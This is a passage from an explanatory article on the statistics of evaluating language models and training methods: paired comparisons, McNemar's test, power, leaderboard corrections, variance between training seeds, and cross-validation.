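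| Difference in the population, paired | 3 ± 6.6 points | 3 ± 2.4 points |
| Difference in the population, unpaired | 3 ± 8.8 points | 3 ± 8.8 points |

B is certainly better on these 200 questions in both columns, because neither model's answers would change in a rerun.

For the population, each D_i is +1, −1 or 0, so the average of D_i² is the share of questions on which the models differ. Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance. With 26 gains and 20 losses, the half-width of the interval is:

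1.96 × √((46/200 − 0.03²)/200) ≈ 0.066

With six gains and no losses, it is:

1.96 × √((6/200 − 0.03²)/200) ≈ 0.024

In the 26–20 case, another 200 questions could easily include more that A wins, and the interval runs from −3.6 to 9.6 points. In the 6–0 case, A wins no questions, and the interval excludes zero.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It assumes that each model is equally likely to be the one that is right on any such question. If there are n of these questions, the number that a given model gets right then behaves like the number of heads in n fair coin tosses. The p-value is the probability, under this assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), a paper on a Yiddish language model, uses the exact version of the test to compare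 that model with Llama 3.1 8B at finding the dictionary forms of words.

For six wins out of six, this probability is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. For 26 out of 46 it is about 0.46, so nearly half of all series of 46 fair coin tosses would be at least as uneven. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't enter the calculation, because they don't favour either model.

When both models are deterministic, the only randomness is in the choice of questions, so a p-value of 0.46 is no reason to doubt B's lead on the 200 questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* states that unless the questions are a sample from a population, the gap is "a fixed quantity" and needs no test. This holds only for deterministic models. If the answers vary between runs, the gap needs an interval even on fixed questions.

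McNemar's test is too conservative for that purpose. With one run per model, the variance it uses exceeds the run variance by the average of (p_{B,i} − p_{A,i})². This excess comes from the models' differences on particular questions, which aren't noise when the dataset is fixed. The test also requires a single mark per question, so the intervals above are a better choice for evaluators with several runs. It also treats the items as independent, so the p-value may be too small if words from the same text share a source of error.

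Wang shows that the bootstrap, the normal approximation and the coin-toss calculation all lead to nearly the same quantity:

z = (wins − losses)/√(wins + losses)

This is 6/√46 = 0.88 for the 26–20 split and 6/√6 = 2.45 for the 6–0 split. The normal approximation gives p-values of 0.38 and 0.014, somewhat smaller than the exact ones. A variant of the exact test called mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.38 and 0.016. Arawjo recommends mid-p for benchmarks with 15 to 100 right-or-wrong items.

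For intervals at such sizes, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary win for each model before applying the usual formula. In the 6–0 case, this method gives an interval of about 0.3 to 5.7 points, slightly wider than the ordinary interval of 0.6 to 5.4. In simulations, it had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues examined for paired data.

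### How many questions does a comparison need?

A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed one will fall short half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, which statisticians call 80% power, the true difference must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. With δ for the true difference, the required number of questions is:

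N = 2.80² × (ω² + (μ_{w,A} + μ_{w,B})/R)/δ²

In the 26–20 case the expression in brackets is 0.229, so detecting a three-point difference takes 7.85 × 0.229/0.03², or about 2,000 questions. With 200 questions, the chance of a significant result is only about 14%, even if B really is three points better. In the 6–0 case about 250 questions are enough.

These figures assume a true difference of three points, but the 26–20 data are compatible with anything from a small lead for A to a large one for B. Evaluators planning a benchmark should therefore calculate the number of questions from the smallest difference that would matter to them. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference requires 969 questions when ω² = 1/9 and there is no run variance, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

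Extra runs can replace some of these questions, but not all of them. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, the same ω² and a run variance of 1/6 for each model, increasing the number of runs from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to about 6.6.

For the fixed dataset, enough runs can detect any difference between the two models. If both models have a run variance of 0.06, six runs of each can detect a three-point difference on 200 given questions with 80% power.

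*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* applies the standard of 80% power to all 40 pairwise comparisons of five open models on four benchmarks, and finds that the benchmark is too small in 11 of them. Those 11 include every comparison with a gap of up to two points and none with a gap above five. For example, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. The normal approximation to McNemar's test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054, so whether the difference is significant at the 5% level depends on which version is used. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

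Pairing reduced the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15 in these comparisons. But standard power calculators can mislead users who adjust for pairing by hand. With accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between the marks, the comparison requires 1,028 questions. Three of the five formulas and programs the paper checked return a number meant for one of two separate samples. Multiplying that number by 1 − 0.3 gives 515, about half the questions needed.

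### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

In the 200-question example, the separate population intervals are 70% ± 6.4 points for A and 73% ± 6.2 for B. They overlap heavily in both cases, although the paired results support B's lead in the 6–0 case. A University of Edinburgh course gives a more extreme example, in which one model's error measure is 0.1 lower than another's on each of 1,000 test cases. The model with the lower error is almost certainly better, even if the standard error of each average is 0.5.

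Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test, even for models tested on separate sets of questions. Two intervals of ± 6 points overlap until the scores are 12 points apart, but independent errors partly cancel, so the interval for the difference is ± 8.5 points (6 × √2). A gap of 10 points is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap.

The reverse inference is safe for a single comparison. The standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two separate standard errors, whatever the correlation, so if two valid 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference is significant at the 5% level. When they do overlap, readers need the question-level results. If a developer can't publish those, the correlation r between the two models' marks is enough:

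SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller recommends reporting this correlation alongside the difference and its standard error. The unpaired formula is still useful when two developers report their scores separately, or when the models answered different random subsets of a benchmark.

### What Wang measured

Wang's study, first posted in December 2025 and later revised, measures how large these variances are in practice. Wang computes the variance of the paired difference for every pair of models with question-level results on the same benchmark, more than 100,000 pairs in total. Where there are repeated answers, Wang also splits this variance into a part from the questions and a part from the runs.

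With one run per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single score, √(s(1 − s)/N), which is 3.2 points in the 200-question example. The 26–20 split has a standard error of 3.4 points and the 6–0 split only 1.2, so evaluators should normally expect results like 26–20. The rule fails for models that are close to guessing on multiple-choice questions, because the two models' results are then nearly independent and the standard error is larger.

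Wang explains the rule with a simple theory. It assumes that both models have the same success probability on any given question, and that these probabilities follow a Beta(s, 1 − s) distribution, which puts much of its weight near 0 and 1. Half of each score's total variance, s(1 − s), then comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs. When one score is subtracted from the other, the question variance cancels and the two run variances add up to s(1 − s) again.

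On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these figures for two typical models with accuracies near 50%:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

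The theory accounts for this pattern. At 50% accuracy, each model's question variance and run variance are both about 0.125. An unpaired comparison with one run per model includes all four variances, which sum to 0.5, so the standard error over 164 questions is √(0.5/164), or 5.5 points. Averaging over runs removes the two run variances, and pairing removes the two question variances, so either one alone reduces the standard error to √(0.25/164), or 3.9 points. Doing both leaves only ω², the variance from differences in which questions are hard for each model. A standard error of 1 to 2 points means that ω² is roughly 0.02 to 0.07.

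Other benchmarks show the same tendency. For pairs of models on MATH500, the standard error from the questions is typically less than half of that from a single evaluation run. Wang also compares two training runs that start from the same checkpoint (a saved state of a model) on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. There, the standard error from the questions is about a sixth of that from a single evaluation run. With 36 evaluation runs per question, the two standard errors would be equal, and the comparison could detect differences about a quarter as large as with one run.

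Developers often judge such experiments by their training curves, which plot the score on a test set as training goes on. Wang regards separated curves as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable lead, because every point on both curves comes from the same questions, so the curves' fluctuations show none of the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two deterministic models could stay exactly two questions apart throughout training, and another test set might reverse their order.

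In the SWE-bench example, the two models' curves were separate throughout, but an unpaired bootstrap over the questions did not show a clear difference between the models. The paired bootstrap gave a lead of 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints, which reduces the run noise, raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors. The curves happened to be a good guide here because the models were so similar that nearly all the noise came from the runs, and the curves alone could not have shown that.

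### More runs or more questions?

Wang's results seem to contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that the question variance of a single score was typically about three times the run variance. Both findings can hold because pairing removes much of the question variance and none of the run variance. If two models have the same σ_b² and μ_w, and r is now the correlation between their success probabilities, the two parts of the difference's variance are:

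From the questions: 2σ_b²(1 − r)

From one run of each model: 2μ_w

The runs contribute more whenever r is greater than 1 − μ_w/σ_b². For a benchmark like the one in the earlier worked example, with σ_b² = 0.18 and μ_w = 0.06, that means a correlation above two-thirds. With 100 questions, the half-widths of the 95% intervals for the difference are:

| | One run | Five runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
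| Population, r = 0 | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 11.8 points |
| Population, r = 0.5 | 10.7 points | 8.9 points | 8.3 points |
| Population, r = 0.8 | 8.6 points | 6.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Population, r = 0.95 | 7.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.6 points |
| Fixed dataset | 6.8 points | 3.0 points | 0 points |

Running a model five times instead of once narrows the population interval for its score on this benchmark by only a tenth. For the difference between two models with a correlation of 0.8, five runs narrow the interval by 29%, as much as doubling the number of questions would. The more alike the models are, the closer the population interval for their difference comes to the fixed-dataset interval.

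Temperature also contributes to the difference between these findings. Zhou and colleagues mostly used a temperature of 0.3, while Wang finds that variation between runs tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.

The balance is also different when only the grading varies. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) studies leaderboards where a language model judges the answers, and has the judge grade the same answers repeatedly. On Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended prompts, the judge's inconsistency alone made three or four of nine neighbouring pairs indistinguishable. The choice of prompts mattered more, and would have left five to seven pairs indistinguishable even with a perfectly consistent judge. This doesn't conflict with Wang's result, because repeating the verdicts doesn't average out randomness in the models' own answers.

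Evaluators deciding how to spend a budget should therefore measure the variance of the difference they care about. If good new questions are free, one run of each is still best for the population. If a question costs c_p and a run costs c_g, the earlier calculation gives, for two similar models:

R* = √(μ_w·c_p/(ω²·c_g))

This is the formula for a single score with ω² in place of σ_b². In the worked example, five runs per question were best for a single score if a question cost 75 times as much as a run. For a difference between two models, five runs are best if a question costs 30 times as much as a run when the correlation is 0.8, and only 7.5 times as much when it is 0.95. Repeated runs are therefore most useful for comparing slightly different versions of one model, and least useful for estimating how good a single model is.

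However, averaging over many runs can make a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines one model that is right 60% of the time on each of 100 true-or-false questions and another that is right 61% of the time. Enough runs will show that the second is better on average. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

Average accuracy can favour the wrong model for a particular use. Suppose one model has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second has the higher average accuracy, 50% against 10%, but if users can check solutions and try repeatedly, the first will eventually solve every problem. Even a precise interval for the difference in average accuracy doesn't show which model can solve more problems with repeated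 attempts.

### Comparing a whole leaderboard

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, about two of the 45 differences would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Someone who searches a leaderboard for significant differences needs to correct for this, unlike someone who compares only two models chosen before seeing any results.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 45 comparisons, each p-value must be below 0.0011, which keeps the chance of even one false difference at 5% or less. A model with no losses would then need at least eleven wins instead of six. The 26–20 case would need about 4,300 questions instead of 2,000.

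Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer differences. It sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/45, the next with 0.05/44 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false differences among those declared significant, so it suits readers who can tolerate a few mistakes in a long list.

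The correction should cover all pairs of models on the leaderboard, not only the nine pairs of neighbours. The results determine which models are neighbours, so anyone who tests neighbours has in effect looked at all the pairs. *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for comparing language models, corrects for every comparison made, including those that nobody reports. It applies Holm's method to all 36 pairs of nine older models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight pairs of neighbours were not significantly different, including two with gaps of 1.0 and 1.3 points. The analysis used only published totals, so paired results might show significant differences in some of these three pairs.

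Zhou and colleagues found 12 of 15 pairs unresolved using paired comparisons, without correcting for the number of comparisons. Such a correction could have left more pairs unresolved, but not fewer. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, correcting for all 40 comparisons raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14. The paper also considers evaluators who check the results as data arrive and stop when they see a significant difference. A test that remains valid under continuous checking needs about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test.

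Bonferroni's correction can be stricter than necessary when the comparisons are strongly correlated, as they are when all models answer the same questions. For p-values, Arawjo recommends methods that use the structure of the comparisons, such as Shaffer's or, with at least 30 items, Romano and Wolf's. For intervals that should all contain their targets at once, the recommendation is Šidák's method. With 45 comparisons, it raises the confidence level of each interval from 95% to about 99.9%, which makes the intervals about 1.7 times as wide.

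An evaluator can also turn the tests into an interval for each model's rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) does this by counting how many models are significantly better than a given model and how many are significantly worse. If two of ten models are significantly better and four are significantly worse, the interval runs from third to sixth. The method uses Holm's correction for the comparisons involving that model. Its 95% coverage applies to each model separately, so a reader who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs intervals that cover all the ranks simultaneously. That reader also has to allow for the bias in the winner's score.

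Bootstrapping the ranks directly is less reliable than basing intervals on tests. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, when some models were equally good, bootstrap intervals covered the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for intervals based on tests. Equally good models share a range of ranks, and an interval counts as correct only if it contains the whole range.

None of these corrections makes up for choosing the wrong unit. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) ranks 15 models on MMLU, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. The ranking is the same whichever unit is used, but its certainty depends on the unit. Treating all 570,000 results per model as independent separates the models clearly, but supports no conclusion about new subjects or questions. With subjects as the units, several models'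 rank intervals overlap, and three models could rank fourth. With prompt wordings as the units, the ranking is again nearly certain, because changing the wording affects the differences between models much less than changing the subject does.

The same problem can affect a large gap between just two models. On MMLU-Pro, the models ranked fourth and fifth in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* differed by 6.6 points. If the questions are independent, 432 are enough to detect such a gap with 80% power, and the benchmark has 12,032. But the gap comes mainly from a few of the 14 subjects. The lead is well established if the subjects would stay the same, but if a new version of the benchmark could cover different subjects, the required number of questions rises to 13,621, more than the benchmark contains.

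## What changes when the claim is about a training method?

The intervals so far describe the accuracy of finished models. Researchers who propose a new training method usually want to show that it tends to produce good models. One high-scoring model is weak evidence of that, because another training run with the same method could produce a better or worse one.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, illustrated the difference with two products. A company that makes blood-cell classification instruments trains a classifier and builds it into them, so the company needs to know how accurate that classifier is. A company that sells a junk-mail filter ships the learning algorithm itself, which keeps training on each user's mail, so the company needs to know how accurate the algorithm's classifiers usually are.

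Dietterich named four sources of random variation: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the learning algorithm, and wrong labels in the test data. A single training run with a large enough test set can deal with variation from the choice of test data, but only repeated training can reveal the effects of the training data and the algorithm's randomness. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) adds tuning to this list, in which researchers try settings such as the learning rate before the final training.

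Here, a "training" is one complete execution of a training method, since "run" already means one attempt at a question. T is the number of trainings. A method's population accuracy is the average population accuracy of the models it might produce.

### Sixty thousand trainings

In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan used four training lengths, from no training to 64 epochs (passes through the training data), and repeated each one 60,000 times. Runs of the same length differed only in the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them.

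After 64 epochs, the networks averaged 94.42% accuracy on the test set, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points between training runs. The best and worst networks were 1.4 points apart. Some seeds gave more than 95%, so training many times and keeping the best network can give over a tenth fewer errors on this test set than the average network makes.

To find out whether this luck carries over to new images, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images each. The network with the highest score on one half was no better than average on the other. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. Among networks trained for just four epochs, however, those that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

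The fully trained networks' errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

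### How much of the spread is real?

The earlier notation still works if we replace runs with trainings. Let p_i be the chance that a newly trained network classifies image i correctly, and μ_w the average of p_i(1 − p_i). If errors on different images were independent, the score on N images would have variance μ_w/N between trainings. For Jordan's networks this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the measured 0.149.

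The small excess is evidence of real differences between networks. Writing V for the measured variance of the test score between trainings, Jordan estimates the variance of population accuracy between trainings as:

σ̂_t² = N/(N − 1) × (V − μ_w/N)

V is the sum of every image's variance and the covariances between every ordered pair of different images, divided by N². The variances contribute μ_w/N to V. This part would be there even if all the networks were equally good, because they would still get different images wrong. Subtracting it leaves the covariances, which are positive on average when some networks are better than others, because a network that gets one image right is then more likely to get others right too. There are N(N − 1) covariances but their sum was divided by N², so multiplying by N/(N − 1) gives their average. Jordan proves that the average covariance between two randomly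 drawn images equals the variance of population accuracy, so the estimate is unbiased.

With the rounded figures, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.0012, and its square root is 0.034 points. Jordan's estimate is 0.033. The variance of the test score is therefore about 20 times the variance of population accuracy.

This estimate is a small difference between two larger numbers, so it takes many training runs. The relative error of a variance estimated from T runs is about √(2/T), and the excess here is only 5% of V. About 3,000 runs are needed before the excess is twice its standard error. A researcher with five seeds can roughly measure the spread of the test scores, but can't tell how much of it comes from real differences in accuracy.

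Jordan also explains why equally good networks get different test scores. Suppose a task has two classes and a share q of the trained networks puts a certain image in the first class. The networks are calibrated as a group if a share q of all such images really belongs in that class. A network's error rate on these images is then 2q(1 − q), and the variance of its result on each one is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaging over all images gives:

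V ≈ error rate/(2N)

With a 10% error rate and 10,000 test images, the score would vary between training runs by about 0.22 points even if every network had the same population accuracy. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by grouping the ten CIFAR-10 classes in different ways, and it predicted the measured spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996).

### Two opposite errors

The spread between seeds on one test set overstates the real differences between trained models, and it understates the uncertainty about the method's population accuracy.

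A network that scores 95.0% is 0.58 points above Jordan's average. Only a twentieth of the variance between seeds reflects real differences in accuracy, so the network's expected advantage on new images is about a twentieth of that lead, or 0.03 points. When someone publishes the best of many seeds, most of its lead over the average comes from chance on these 10,000 images.

The opposite error comes from averaging over seeds and treating the result as the method's accuracy on new images. If T networks take the same test, the variance of their average score is:

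Var(average score) = σ_b²/N + V/T

Here σ_b² is the variance of p_i from image to image. More trainings reduce only the second term. Jordan's figures are enough to estimate the first. The total variance of a right-or-wrong mark is 0.9442 × 0.0558 = 0.0527, and μ_w is 10,000 × 0.00145² = 0.0210, which leaves 0.0317 for σ_b². The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

| Trainings | From the seeds | From the choice of images | Both |
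|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.178 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.015 | 0.178 | 0.18 |
| 60,000 | 0.0006 | 0.178 | 0.18 |

After 60,000 trainings, the average score on these test images is known to about a thousandth of a point, but the method's accuracy on the population behind them is still uncertain by ±0.35 points at the 95% level. At that point, the error from the choice of images is about 300 times the error from the seeds. Even with only five trainings, a standard error that includes only variation between seeds is almost three times too small for a claim about the population.

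The usual formula for a single model, √(s(1 − s)/N), gives 0.23 points, which matches the top row. This is about right for how much one network's score would vary over new sets of test images, which is what the formula is meant to describe. As Jordan points out, it overstates the variance between trainings by a factor of about 2.5.

The variance of the difference between two methods has the same form. If researchers train T networks with each method and test them all on the same N images, it is ω²/N + (V_A + V_B)/T, where ω² is again the variance of the gap from image to image. If a new method has the same spread between seeds as Jordan's and is 0.1 points better on the 10,000 test images, detecting that gain with 80% power takes 2.80² × 2 × 0.149²/0.1², or about 35 trainings of each method. If the two methods' success rates on individual images have a correlation of 0.95, the choice of images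 alone contributes a standard error of 0.056 points. The population interval therefore can't be narrower than ± 0.11, and an observed gain of 0.1 points would not be significant for the population however many networks the researchers trained.

### When some trainings are really better

Jordan found the same pattern on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but not when training was short or unstable. BERT is an early language model, which Jordan trained further to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviations between trainings, in points, were:

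| Network | Trainings | On the test set | In the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The small population figures for ImageNet and BERT-Base are rough, because with 1,000 trainings the excess variance is less than twice its standard error. The large figure for BERT-Large is clear. Its test accuracy could vary by more than 15 points between trainings, and nearly all of that variance came from differences in accuracy on the population. It therefore makes sense to train BERT-Large several times and keep the network with the best validation score. With BERT-Base, the 15% of seeds with the best validation scores beat the average test accuracy by only 0.09 points.

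A learning rate that is too high can also create real differences between training runs. On CIFAR-10, doubling it from the best value raised the standard deviation of the test score only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that the variance in population accuracy increased fivefold.

The other exception is test data that differ from the training data. The accuracy of the same 1,000 ImageNet networks had a population standard deviation of 0.181 points on ImageNet-R, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, three collections of unusual images. On ImageNet-V2, a remade version of the ordinary test set, it was 0.071. With the standard deviation found on ImageNet-Sketch, the best and worst of 50 trained networks would differ by more than a point on average.

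A network that was good at one kind of unusual image wasn't generally good at the others. Scores on ImageNet-Sketch were essentially unrelated to scores on ObjectNet. The strongest relation was between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, which both contain many sketch-like images. Two networks can therefore be equally good on the population behind the test set but differ on the images a user has. Jordan doesn't know why the variance appears when the data shift.

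### Seeds in language-model training

A trained image classifier gives the same answer every time, so the seed was the only source of randomness in Jordan's test scores. A language model's answers can also vary between runs. Wang counts variation from runs, training seeds, tuning and the number of training steps as prediction noise, because researchers could in principle measure all of it by making new predictions on the same questions. But extra runs of one model average out only the variation between runs, so reducing the variation between trained models, which matters when the claim is about the method, requires training more models.

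Few groups can afford to train a large language model repeatedly. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten seven-billion-parameter models on the same 210 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. The table compares the spread between seeds with the usual standard error for a single model, obtained by dividing the half-width of the paper's 95% interval by 1.96. Both are averages over 21 stages of training.

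| Benchmark | Questions | Standard deviation between seeds | Standard error for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 2.15 | 4.2 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.11 | 2.0 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, answer by letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, answer by text | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues observe that the seed spread is generally well below the 95% interval, but this compares one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors. If we compare one standard deviation with one standard error, the seed spread is larger on BIG-Bench Hard and on MMLU with answers by letter.

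This suggests real differences between the models. By Jordan's formula, if models are equally good and score s, their variance between trainings is on average at most s(1 − s)/N. On MMLU with answers by letter, the excess over this limit implies a standard deviation in population accuracy of at least √(0.57² − 0.37²), or about 0.4 points. This figure is rough because it comes from only ten seeds.

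The models may not have differed in knowledge, though. When they answered by letter, they scored 25.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so the differences could have come from something as trivial as a preference for one letter. When the same models chose between the answer texts instead, they scored 37.5% and the spread between seeds fell to 0.22 points.

Madaan and colleagues suggest that developers comparing two mixtures of training data could use the seed spread instead of the wider confidence interval, because it is closer to what such a comparison needs. This would let them detect smaller improvements. Wang objects that seeds tested on the same questions leave out the variation from the choice of questions. The suggestion works for a claim about the benchmark's own questions. For a claim about the population, the ordinary interval is often too wide because it ignores pairing,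 but the seed spread omits ω², which the interval must also include. Developers can estimate ω² from the question-level results of both sets of models.

### New data and new tuning

Changing the seed doesn't change the training data or the tuned settings. Bouthillier and colleagues changed each source of variation separately on five tasks: two with images, two with text, and one that involved predicting whether protein fragments bind to an immune-system molecule. For each source of randomness in training, they trained 200 times and held everything else fixed. To vary the data, they drew a training set from the available examples, with repeats allowed, and tested the network on examples left out of the draw.

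Resampling the data caused the most variance. Random starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the training examples. To measure the variance from tuning, the researchers repeated the whole search for good settings 20 times with each of several search methods, keeping the other seeds fixed. On average, tuning added about as much variance as the starting weights did.

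Most of the "data" variance was probably due to the test examples, so it doesn't show that the choice of training data matters more than anything else. Each resample changed both the training and test examples, and the resulting variance was close to what the usual formula predicts from the size of the test set alone. Jordan's figures fit this explanation. Jordan never changed the training data, yet the seeds' variance of 0.149² is only about 40% of the total of 0.23² for one network on a new test set.

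The variances from different sources don't add up to the total either, because long training amplifies tiny differences until almost any change has the same effect as a new seed. When Jordan trained networks for 64 epochs and changed only the starting weights, the standard deviation was 0.158 points, compared with 0.160 when everything random changed. After 128 epochs, a network with a single starting weight multiplied by 1.001 disagreed with the original on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two unrelated seeds.

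Fixing a source of variation can make an average less accurate, even though the individual results look more consistent. Bouthillier and colleagues show that when several trainings share the same data split and tuned settings, their scores are correlated, so the design effect limits how much additional trainings can improve the average. When only the starting weights changed, a large number of trainings was worth about two complete repetitions with new data splits and new tuning, and that was the best result among the five tasks. Changing everything except the tuning raised this to between 2 and 100 repetitions, depending on the task. Running 100 trainings this way took 21 hours of computing, while repeating the tuning each time took 1,070 hours.

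Bouthillier and colleagues therefore recommend randomising as much as the budget allows. They count an improvement as meaningful if method A beats method B in at least 75% of paired trainings. They declare A better only if the confidence interval for that share lies entirely above 50% and extends beyond 75%. In their simulations, this rule produced a false winner about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single trainings produced a false winner about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. But the share of wins also depends on the size of the test set. With Jordan's spread between seeds, a method that is 0.1 points better would win 68% of the time on 10,000 test images. On 40,000 images, the same gain would win about 81% of the time and count as meaningful.

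### Splits that overlap

With enough data, researchers can avoid resampling. Dietterich describes dividing a large dataset into one test set and several separate training sets, then training each method on every training set. Researchers with less data have to reuse examples, so the results are no longer independent.

When Dietterich wrote, a popular test was to split the data at random into training and test sets about 30 times, train both methods each time, and apply an ordinary t-test to the differences in their scores. This test often found differences between equally good methods. Both the training sets and the test sets overlapped across splits, so 30 splits contained much less information than 30 new datasets.

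Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, work out a correction. Suppose there are J splits, each with n₁ training and n₂ test examples, and that the scores on different splits have variance σ² and correlation ρ. Their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J). The sample variance S² of the J scores is only σ²(1 − ρ) on average, because anything that all the splits have in common doesn't show up in the differences between them. Combining the two gives:

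Var(average) = (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)) × S²

Researchers can't easily estimate ρ, so Nadeau and Bengio substitute the share of the data in each test set, n₂/(n₁ + n₂). Two random test sets have about that share of their examples in common, and the substitution would be exact if the result on an example didn't depend on which training set the method used. The variance becomes (1/J + n₂/n₁) × S².

With 15 splits that each hold out a tenth of the data, the uncorrected factor is 1/15, or 0.067, and the corrected one is 1/15 + 1/9, or 0.178, which makes the corrected interval 1.6 times as wide. More splits would shrink the uncorrected variance towards zero, but the corrected variance never falls below S²/9, just as more runs on the same questions can't remove the uncertainty about the population. In simulations with datasets of 300 examples from a letter-recognition task, the uncorrected test rejected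 true null hypotheses far too often, while the corrected test was usually accurate or slightly cautious.

Dietterich's solution is to split the data randomly into halves five times. Both methods train on each half and are tested on the other, so the two training sets within a split don't overlap. Dietterich recommends this test when it is practical to train each method ten times, and McNemar's test when each can be trained only once. McNemar's test treats the two trained models as given, so it supports a claim about the methods only if the variation between trainings is small. Jordan's results suggest that the variation is often small for long, stable training on a fixed dataset, but this would be a bad assumption for BERT-Large.

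K-fold cross-validation is a more common way to reuse data. Researchers divide the examples into K equal parts, or folds, train K models, each with a different fold left out, and test each model on its omitted fold. Every example is in exactly one test set. But with ten folds, any two training sets share eight of their nine folds, and each example also helps to train the nine models tested on the other folds.

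The variance of a cross-validation score depends on the variance of a single example's error, the covariance between errors in the same fold, and the covariance between errors in different folds. One cross-validation shows only how much errors vary within folds and how much the averages vary between folds, and these two measurements can't determine all three unknowns. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution of data.

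The usual interval sets both covariances to zero, which can make it much too narrow. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a dataset of 90 examples and 1,000 variables. The nominal 90% intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to reach 90% coverage. They propose nested cross-validation, which repeats cross-validation inside the training folds to estimate how far the cross-validation estimate typically is from the true error rate. Its coverage was close to nominal in many of the cases where the usual interval failed.

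Bates and colleagues also prove that, for linear regression by least squares, cross-validation estimates the average accuracy of models trained on other datasets of the same size better than it estimates the accuracy of the final model trained on all the data. Researchers would naturally take the score as the final model's accuracy. With the input variables fixed, however, the score is independent of that model's true error, so cross-validating a second dataset with the same inputs and new outcomes would be just as informative about the model trained on the first.

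The same is true if researchers set aside a test set, measure a model's error on it and then retrain on all the data. If nobody retrains the model afterwards, its benchmark score measures that model directly. The score is evidence about the training method only if researchers repeat the training or give an argument that repeated runs would differ little.

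## Why can accuracy on new questions fall outside the interval?

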